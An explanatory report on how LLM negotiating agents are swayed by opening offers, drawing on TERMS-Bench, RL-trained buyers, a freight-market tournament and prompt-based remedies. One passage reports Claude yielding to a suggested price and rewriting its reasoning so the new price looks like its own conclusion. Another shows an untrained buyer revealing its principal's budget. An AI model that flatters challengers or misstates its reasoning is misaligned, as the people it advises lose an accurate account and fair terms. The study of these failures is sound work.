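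Average gains also hide susceptibility. Suppose Carla is willing to pay up to $550. One buyer acting for her always pays $450, while another pays $400 after an ask of $600 and $500 after an ask of $900. If both asks are equally common, each buyer's average gain is $100. Once sellers learn to ask $900 every time, the second buyer's gain falls to $50, while the first's stays at $100.

An agent that concedes easily can have a high deal rate, since it will rarely miss a deal if it accepts every price within its limit. But conceding doesn't always raise the deal rate. The model that Bergemann and colleagues describe as cautious and quick to concede had the lowest deal rate as a buyer, as well as the smallest share of the gains.

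### When harsh openings remove deals

Researchers who count only completed deals can conclude that the opening offer affects prices when it doesn't. Suppose Carla's agent negotiates 100 times with a seller who opens at $600 and 100 times with one who opens at $900. In each set, the agent will pay exactly $400 for the half of the bicycles that are worn and exactly $500 for the half in good condition. The opening doesn't change either figure, but a seller who starts at $900 takes longer to lower the price, and 40 of the 50 negotiations over worn bicycles in that set run out of time.

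| | After $600 | After $900 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals at $400 | 50 | 10 |
| Deals at $500 | 50 | 50 |
| Impasses | 0 | 40 |
| Average price in completed deals | $450 | $483 |
| Carla's average gain in completed deals | $100 | $67 |
| Carla's average gain over all negotiations | $100 | $40 |

The agent never pays more for the same bicycle, but the average price rises by $33 because the harsh opening has removed most of the cheap deals from the average. Carla's main cost comes from the lost deals, which the average price doesn't include.

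Impasses can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a higher opening would raise every price by $100, from $400 to $500 in half the negotiations and from $500 to $600 in the other half. The agent refuses to pay $600, so only the $500 deals are completed. The average completed price then rises from $450 to $500, which is half the real effect.

Assigning openings at random doesn't prevent either error, because negotiations drop out of the sample of deals after the assignment, when they end in impasse. The researcher should report the impasse rate at each opening and count an impasse as zero gain. The first counteroffer is again useful, because the agent makes one unless it accepts or leaves immediately.

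Counting impasses changes some published results. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a simple program that moved 10 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. In completed deals, GPT-4o-mini captured 36.3 per cent of the bargaining range and the program captured 30.7 per cent. But GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in only 52.2 per cent of the negotiations where one was possible, compared with 94.5 per cent for the program. When impasses are counted as zero, the shares fall to 18.9 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 29.0 per cent for the program.

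### The scripted counterpart in TERMS-Bench

These results come from TERMS-Bench, a negotiation benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026. The tested model negotiates to buy or sell one item over up to ten rounds against a counterpart run by a program. The model is told its own limit but not the counterpart's limit, urgency to make a deal, or stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

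The program decides whether the counterpart accepts, makes an offer or leaves. GPT-5.2, a language model, puts the decision into words but can't change it. The counterpart never accepts a price worse than its limit. It can leave only from the halfway point onwards, and only if the tested model's latest offer is beyond that limit. Researchers can therefore trace an impasse to specific offers, which is difficult when a language model makes the counterpart's decisions.

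When the counterpart is a seller, its opening price is roughly

opening = *r* + *d* × *φ* × (*M* − *r*)

where *r* is its lowest acceptable price and *M* is the highest price the rules allow. The harshness *d* is a random number from 0.20 to 0.80 that the tested model never sees. The factor *φ* makes aggressive sellers open higher and urgent ones lower, and the program adds a little random noise.

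Zhang and colleagues randomised the harshness, *d*, so that a model couldn't work out the seller's limit from the seller's opening price. Suppose prices can run from 0 to 100, *φ* is 1 and there is no noise. If *d* were always 0.5, an opening of 70 would reveal a limit of 40. With *d* anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, the same opening is compatible with any limit from 0 to 62.5. The opening still carries some information about the limit, so a good buyer shouldn't ignore it.

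A harsher opening also raises the seller's later prices. In each round, the seller gives up a fraction of the distance between its last price and its limit. If that fraction is 30 per cent and the limit is 40, a seller that opens at 52 next asks about 48, while one that opens at 88 next asks about 74. A harsher opening could therefore raise the final price even if the buyer made the same offers. The buyer's first counteroffer avoids this problem because it comes before the seller's second price.

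### What the benchmark found

Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, split evenly between buying and selling and between opening and responding. In a third of them, no price suited both sides. All the models faced the same scenarios, so a model couldn't score higher by drawing easier opponents.

Zhang and colleagues report the share of the bargaining range that a model captures, counting impasses as zero, and split it into the deal rate and the share captured in completed deals. They also report agreements reached when no price suited both sides, errors in the model's beliefs about the counterpart, and serious rule violations, such as offering a price beyond the model's own limit. The table shows results for some of the 13 models and for a simple program that conceded 30 per cent of the remaining distance at a time.

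| Agent | Share captured, impasses as zero | Deal rate when a deal was possible | Share captured in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% |
| Program conceding 30% | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% |

A ranking by deal rate would put Doubao above Claude Opus 4.6, although Doubao captured much less for its principal. It would also tie the simple program with Doubao.

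The share that models captured in completed deals varied about as much between models when the counterpart opened (standard deviation 0.12) as when the model opened (0.13). Some models therefore bargain better even when the other side names the first price. But this comparison averages over mild and harsh openings, so a tough model could capture a large share on average and still lose a lot when the opening gets harsher.

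The benchmark provides more direct evidence on how models use information. Some counterparts sent messages that reflected their real stance, while others followed the same pricing rules but used neutral language. An ideal agent should do at least as well with the informative messages as with the neutral ones. All 13 models did worse, capturing 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points less of the bargaining range, and the difference was statistically significant for nine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle.

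Better information about the counterpart didn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible policy for an agent that knew how the program worked, and gave some models the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and stance. For Claude Opus 4.7, these probabilities closed only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy, while telling it the actual values more than closed the gap. An informative opening offer usually provides only probabilities, so models may struggle to respond to one correctly even if they resist random numbers.

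In a second version of the benchmark, 11 of the models bargained over products from Amazon and could see each product's usual price. Following this anchor made sense, because the bargaining range covered only about 1.3 per cent of the prices that the rules allowed, against about 25 per cent in the main version. Claude Opus 4.6's share rose slightly, from 69.4 to 71.0 per cent, while Qwen3.6-Plus's fell from 60.4 to 49.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger models made better use of the usual price. But the allowed prices also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate how the models responded to the usual price.

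### What TERMS-Bench would need to measure susceptibility

TERMS-Bench provides much of what the six-step test needs, but its main measures don't include how much a model's offers change with the opening offer.

| Part of the test | In the main TERMS-Bench experiment |
|---|---|
| Fixed reservation value | Yes, stated in the prompt |
| Scripted opponent | Yes, but a harsher opening also raises its later prices |
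| Random openings | Partly: the harshness is random, but the price also depends on the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance |
| Valuation before and after the opening | No, though models report their beliefs about the counterpart |
| Record of offers, terms and impasses | Yes |
| Random and informed labels | No |

The reported beliefs could partly replace the missing valuations. A model with a fixed limit mainly needs to estimate what the counterpart will accept, and in TERMS-Bench the model reports that estimate. When the model makes the opening offer, it gives its first estimate before seeing any price from the other side, so a researcher could compare that estimate with the next one. But by then the model has also named its own price, which may affect the second estimate.

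Researchers could make the missing measurements with TERMS-Bench, which already records how harsh each opening is and lets them choose soft, medium or harsh ones. Its main set includes 600 negotiations in which a deal is possible and the counterpart opens. Running each at three levels of harshness under both labels would take 3,600 negotiations per model, twice as many as the original experiment. For the random label, researchers could shuffle the opening prices among the scenarios and show them as figures that the model can't accept. The same prices would then appear under both labels, but the shuffled ones would carry no information about the counterpart.

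## What makes a model negotiator more resistant

A remedy can get an agent better prices by making it tougher, more resistant to anchors, or both, and researchers can tell which only by testing the agent at several opening prices. Most people who have tried to improve negotiating agents haven't done this, so they can show that their agents get better prices but not that the agents resist anchors.

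### Warnings and instructions to think

The easiest remedy to try is an extra sentence in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Lou and Sun tested four such prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none was enough to stop the anchoring. The models answered 12 questions after reading a figure that supposedly came from an expert. The prompts told them to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), to start from general principles, to ignore the figure, or to reflect on their answers.

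Telling a model to ignore a number, such as an expert's figure, leaves the number in the model's input and provides no replacement. If the model has only a vague idea of the answer, that number is still the most relevant one it has.

Showing a high figure and a low one together worked better on some questions, and Lou and Sun recommend giving the model hints from several angles. But a second figure can correct the estimate without making the model more resistant. Suppose a buyer gives 80 per cent weight to its own view that a bicycle is worth $500 and 20 per cent to the seller's ask. After an ask of $700, its estimate is $540. If Carla adds a low figure of $300 to the prompt, and the buyer gives that 20 per cent too, the estimate returns to $500, because her figure is as far below $500 as the seller's is above it. But if the seller asks $900 instead, the estimate rises by $40, the same increase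 as without the low figure.

Warnings seemed more useful in bargaining than in Lou and Sun's experiments. Buyers that Takenami and colleagues warned about high opening offers lost less than unwarned buyers. Two features of the bargaining setup may explain the difference. The warning came with concrete advice, and the buyer's prompt included a target price to fall back on, while Lou and Sun's models had no such number.

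The results on reasoning also differ because chain-of-thought prompting has an ordinary model write out some steps, while o1 and QwQ were trained to reason at length. Models trained this way anchored least on Huang and colleagues' questions, but o1 resisted a high opening offer no better than GPT-4o until it was also given the warning. Perhaps reasoning helps mainly when the model has something better than the anchor to reason about, but two buyer models are too few to establish that.

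A simple experiment would show whether a warning makes a buyer less susceptible to anchoring or only tougher. It would present warned and unwarned buyers with asks of $500, $600 and $800, drawn at random, and compare their counteroffers. If the warned buyer offers $50 less at every ask, the warning has only made it tougher. If it offers the same at $500 but $100 less at $800, it has become less susceptible. Other changes to the prompt need the same check on every model, since asking for several estimates instead of one reduced anchoring in one of Jhang's models and introduced it in another.

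### Training a buyer on its results

Training changes the model itself, so the principal doesn't have to find the right words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to act as a buyer. The model negotiates many times, a program, not a person, scores each result, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

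The buyer bargained over Amazon products with another copy of Qwen3-30B, which the software prevented from selling below its cost. If *B* is the buyer's budget, *C* the seller's cost and *p* the agreed price, then

reward = (*B* − *p*) / |*B* − *C*|

An impasse scores 0, and a buyer that offers more than its budget scores −1. For one bottle of cologne, the budget was $56 and the cost was $23.24, so a price of $30 scored (56 − 30)/(56 − 23.24), or about 0.79. When the cost is above the budget, any deal scores below zero, so the buyer does best by leaving.

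The buyer trained for 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each. Before training, it opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, but by rounds 12 to 20 it was opening so low that many talks failed. It then raised its openings, and from about round 30 it lowered them again while still reaching a deal about 90 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues credit this last stage to better persuasion, but they didn't test the trained buyer's prices without its words, so it may simply have learned when to concede.

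They tested the buyer on 128 new products, against the original seller and three versions of it: one told to beg, one to insult the buyer and one to refuse nearly every offer. They also tested the buyer against GPT-5.4 as the seller. The table shows the average rewards.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding | GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 | 0.408 |
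| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 | −0.274 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.227 | 0.026 | 0.182 |

The trained buyer did best against every seller. Its lead over GPT-5.4 against the two harshest sellers is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues report GPT-5.4's rewards as 0.227 and 0.026 in their appendix but 0.126 and −0.001 in the main text.

The results against the GPT-5.4 seller are also inconsistent. The trained buyer reached a deal 75 per cent of the time, and the paper gives 0.408 as both the buyer's average reward and its share of the bargaining range in completed deals. If impasses score zero, a share of 0.408 in three-quarters of the negotiations should give an average reward of about 0.31. The trained buyer would still be well ahead of GPT-5.4 with that lower average.

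The trained buyer became tougher, but it is much less clear that it became harder to influence. Its reward fell by 0.071 when the seller begged and by 0.649 when the seller refused nearly everything, compared with 0.022 and 0.376 for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer did better proportionally against the unyielding seller, keeping 15 per cent of its ordinary reward while GPT-5.4 kept 6 per cent. Its total reward stayed higher mostly because it started higher, as o1's did.

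Liu and colleagues varied the seller's manner but never its opening offer. The buyer always spoke first, and both sides could see a list price that was fixed for each product ($70 for the cologne). The study therefore doesn't measure how the buyer would respond to a seller who opened at $100 instead of $70.

The buyer may have learned to anchor the seller instead. Liu and colleagues print two negotiations over the cologne. The untrained buyer opened at $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer then offered its whole $56 budget and said that was its maximum. The trained buyer opened at $10. The same seller model, with the same cost, replied that it couldn't go below $30, and they agreed on that price. This is only one pair of negotiations, but it is consistent with a buyer that profits from the seller's susceptibility to anchoring and may still be just as susceptible itself.

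### Better terms and fewer deals

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations generated through self-play, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but lowered their deal rates. Reinforcement learning against a fixed leading model then restored many of the deals but reversed some of the improvement in terms.

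Bergemann and colleagues blame this on the scoring, which didn't distinguish an agent that sensibly walked away from one that accepted a harmful deal. They recommend an explicit penalty for breaching the limit. Liu and colleagues used such a penalty, and their buyer went over budget in 0.1 per cent of its negotiations with the ordinary seller, down from about 10 per cent. The two studies used different models and opponents, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

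Bergemann and colleagues measured how aggressively their agents opened, but they didn't assign openings to the opponent either. After the imitation stage, the models captured more similar shares of the gains on cheap and expensive items, even against opponents they had not met in training. They infer that the models had learned to bargain in proportion to an item's price rather than memorising particular prices. However, a high opening ask would have little effect on a buyer that offers 80 per cent of the usual market price, but would raise the offer of a buyer that offers half of whatever the seller asks. These two buyers can earn the same shares as long as sellers' asks follow market prices, so assigning the opponent's openings would help tell them apart.

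Either training method could target resistance to anchoring directly. The developer would draw the seller's opening at random and tell the buyer whether it carries information. A buyer that followed uninformative openings would earn lower rewards, while the informative ones would keep it from learning to ignore all openings. Neither training study tested this proposal.

### Deciding before the seller speaks

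A seller's opening offer can't affect a number that the agent chose before hearing it. Carla could have one copy of a model estimate the bicycle's value from its description and recent sales, then write down a limit and a target price before a second copy starts to bargain. This works only if the second copy keeps to the limit throughout the negotiation.

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) tested how firmly a model keeps to a price it has already recommended. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a retail price for a cotton T-shirt that cost $12 to make. When the prompt suggested no price, Claude's median recommendation was $65 and GPT's was $58. In one part of the study, after the model answered, the researchers asked whether it was sure and mentioned a different price, attributed to a source such as an intern, a manager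 or the consulting firm McKinsey.

Claude often dropped its own price after a single challenge and adopted the suggested one almost exactly. It also rewrote its reasons, so the new price looked like its own conclusion. When the suggestion was far from its first answer but still plausible, its replies clustered at the suggested price or near its original one, with very few in between. Averaging the replies would have made it look as if Claude usually moved part of the way. GPT-5.4 Mini revised its answers more cautiously.

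Under repeated challenges, Claude held out against a price of $10 in 87 per cent of the conversations not already settled, but against $160 in only 19 per cent. A price of $10 guarantees a loss on every shirt. The brief described $160 as a luxury price and called for something cheaper, but it set no maximum. Claude may have held out better against $10 because it had a firm number to compare it with, which would suggest that stated limits help. However, a general reluctance to go low would produce the same result.

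The parallel with bargaining is imperfect because the challenge came from the user whom the model was advising, and an adviser has more reason to listen to its client than a buyer has to listen to a seller. The model also had only a recommendation to defend, not an absolute limit. Still, once a model has written its number into the conversation, the number is only text in its input, and later messages can override it. A limit is safer in the software around the model, which can block any offer above it regardless of how the conversation has influenced the model.

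### One buyer and a $900 ask

Suppose Carla has no contract this time. Based on recent sales, she expects to resell the bicycle for $500, and she wants a profit of at least $20, so the most she will pay is $480. The seller opens at $900, then lowers his price to $750, $640, $560, $500 and $460. He accepts any offer that is at least as high as the price he would ask next.

The table compares three agents. The first has no limit, counters with half the opening ask and then keeps splitting the difference between its own last offer and the seller's latest ask. The second does the same, but software caps its offers at $480. For the third, the software also sets the offers in advance at $380, $410, $435, $455 and $470.

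| Seller asks | No limit | Limit of $480 | Limit and fixed offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | $450 | $450 | $380 |
| $750 | $600 | $480 | $410 |
| $640 | $620, accepted | $480 | $435 |
| $560 | | $480 | $455 |
| $500 | | $480, accepted | $470, accepted |

The agent without a limit pays $620 for a bicycle that Carla can resell for $500. The limit saves her $140, and the fixed offers save another $10.

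If the seller had opened at $600 and come down to $540, $500, $470 and $450, the two agents that split the difference would both have paid $465, and the one with fixed offers $455. The harsh opening costs Carla an extra $155 if her agent has no limit and $15 if it has one. The agent with fixed offers also pays a little more after the harsh opening, because its offers keep rising while the seller takes longer to come down.

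Nearly all of the resistance here came from the limit, because it was close to a good price. If Carla could resell the bicycle for $720 and had set her limit at $700, the limit would have had no effect. The agent that splits the difference would still have paid $620, and the agent with fixed offers would still have paid $470. To stop an agent from drifting towards the seller's number below its limit, Carla also has to set the target and the offers in advance, or at least the rule that produces them.

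All of this follows by arithmetic from the agents' rules. None of the experiments described so far compared a real model with and without such a limit at several opening prices.

### Letting a program choose the numbers

If software chooses every offer, the language model only has to write the message around it. The opponents in TERMS-Bench work this way. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Xia and colleagues in which a fixed program calculated the prices, and they object that this takes the strategy away from the agent. A principal worried about anchoring would want that. It also prevents the model from revealing the principal's limit, as the untrained cologne buyer did, provided the model is never given the limit.

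*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of such programs with language models, set in a simulated freight market. The researchers built nine negotiation programs, called engines, and had them all bargain at once for shippers, who need goods moved, and carriers, who move them. Some engines follow written rules, some search or optimise, and others learned from examples or by reinforcement. The market then matched shippers with carriers according to the prices they had agreed, so an agent could agree a deal and still lose it to a rival.

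The simplest engine shows how a rule can remove susceptibility. On the carrier's side, its offers follow

first offer = target − *d*₀ × *σ*

each later offer = previous offer − *d*₁ × *σ* × *r*ⁿ

where *σ* is the spread of prices on the route, *d*₀ and *d*₁ set the size of the steps, *r* is a fraction that makes each concession smaller than the one before, and *n* counts up from zero. On a route with an average price of $2,000 and a spread of $300, the carrier's limit is $1,850 and its target is $2,150. If *d*₀ is 0.1, *d*₁ is 0.2 and *r* is one half (values chosen for illustration), it asks $2,120, $2,060, $2,030 and $2,015. The shipper's offers appear nowhere in the formula. They affect only whether the carrier accepts, so a lowball opening can't change what it asks. An informative opening can't change it either, so this engine is unmoved rather than resistant, like the buyer who always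 offers $400.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also entered nine language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest engines, one that optimises its expected result and one that learned by imitation, the language models lost significantly 32 times and never won. Llama 3.3 70B did make the highest average profit of any participant on the shippers' side, though not by a significant margin. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a match only 2.5 per cent of the time, because it often took longer than the allowed 90 seconds on the researchers' hardware.

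The tournament results support letting software choose the numbers, but do little to explain why it helps. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues didn't assign different opening offers to the opponents, so the language models may have lost because of anchoring, slowness, weak tactics or the competition for matches. They also didn't enter any of the leading commercial models. In TERMS-Bench, the best of those models did far better than a simple concession program, so replacing a strong model's numbers with a crude rule could make an agent immune to anchors and still cost its principal money.

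More sophisticated software can fail too. One of the tournament's reinforcement-learning engines had trained only on isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it found a match 62 per cent of the time in a balanced market, but only 16 per cent when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them. Another engine had trained against rivals but received different input values in the tournament than in training. On the shippers' side, it lost to every rival in two of the three market conditions. Liu and colleagues' buyer, which trained against a single seller model, could have similar weaknesses that its tests didn't reveal.

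A lighter arrangement lets the model choose the numbers and has a program check them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that inspects each message between two agents and repairs it if necessary before the other side receives it. The experiment used two models, with 30 negotiations in each condition. The models reached agreement in about 97 and 93 per cent of negotiations in free conversation, and in all of them with a fixed format for offers. Adding the checks made the outcomes vary less. The experiment didn't test anchoring, and an agent can consistently settle at a bad price. Such a check would stop Carla's agent from offering $620, but it would allow a needless rise from $400 to $470.

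### Opening first, or having no opening

A buyer that names the first price has no earlier offer from the seller to anchor on, and may anchor the seller instead. It can still lose by opening too generously, as one of the AgoraBench buyers did. Opening first also doesn't make an agent resistant, because the seller's reply can anchor its later offers. The untrained cologne buyer opened first, but raised its offer to its full budget as soon as the seller asked for $60.

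If both sides submit sealed prices, there is no opening offer for either to see before choosing its own number. The principal still depends on the model to choose a good one, and models differ in how well they do this. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a sealed auction in which the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. One of their two models did so in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but bid the exact value in only 3.3 per cent of trials.

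### When the limit is wrong

A limit fixed in advance also blocks revisions that the evidence justifies. Suppose Carla's agent can pay at most $480, and the seller shows a receipt for new wheels that would let Carla resell the bicycle for $620. If the seller won't take less than $540, the agent leaves without a deal, and Carla misses a gain of up to $80.

One possible answer, which none of these studies tested, is to change the limit only in response to evidence other than the seller's price. The software could show the receipt, but not the asking price, to the copy of the model that set the limit, and have it value the bicycle again. This would discard any information in the asking price, a loss that matters most when Carla knows little about bicycles.

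Leaving the model to decide when to revise looks risky. Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeated part of their experiment with vaguer figures, or with some of the financial information missing, and the suggested prices influenced the models about as much as before. A sensible adviser would rely more on other people's figures when it had less information.
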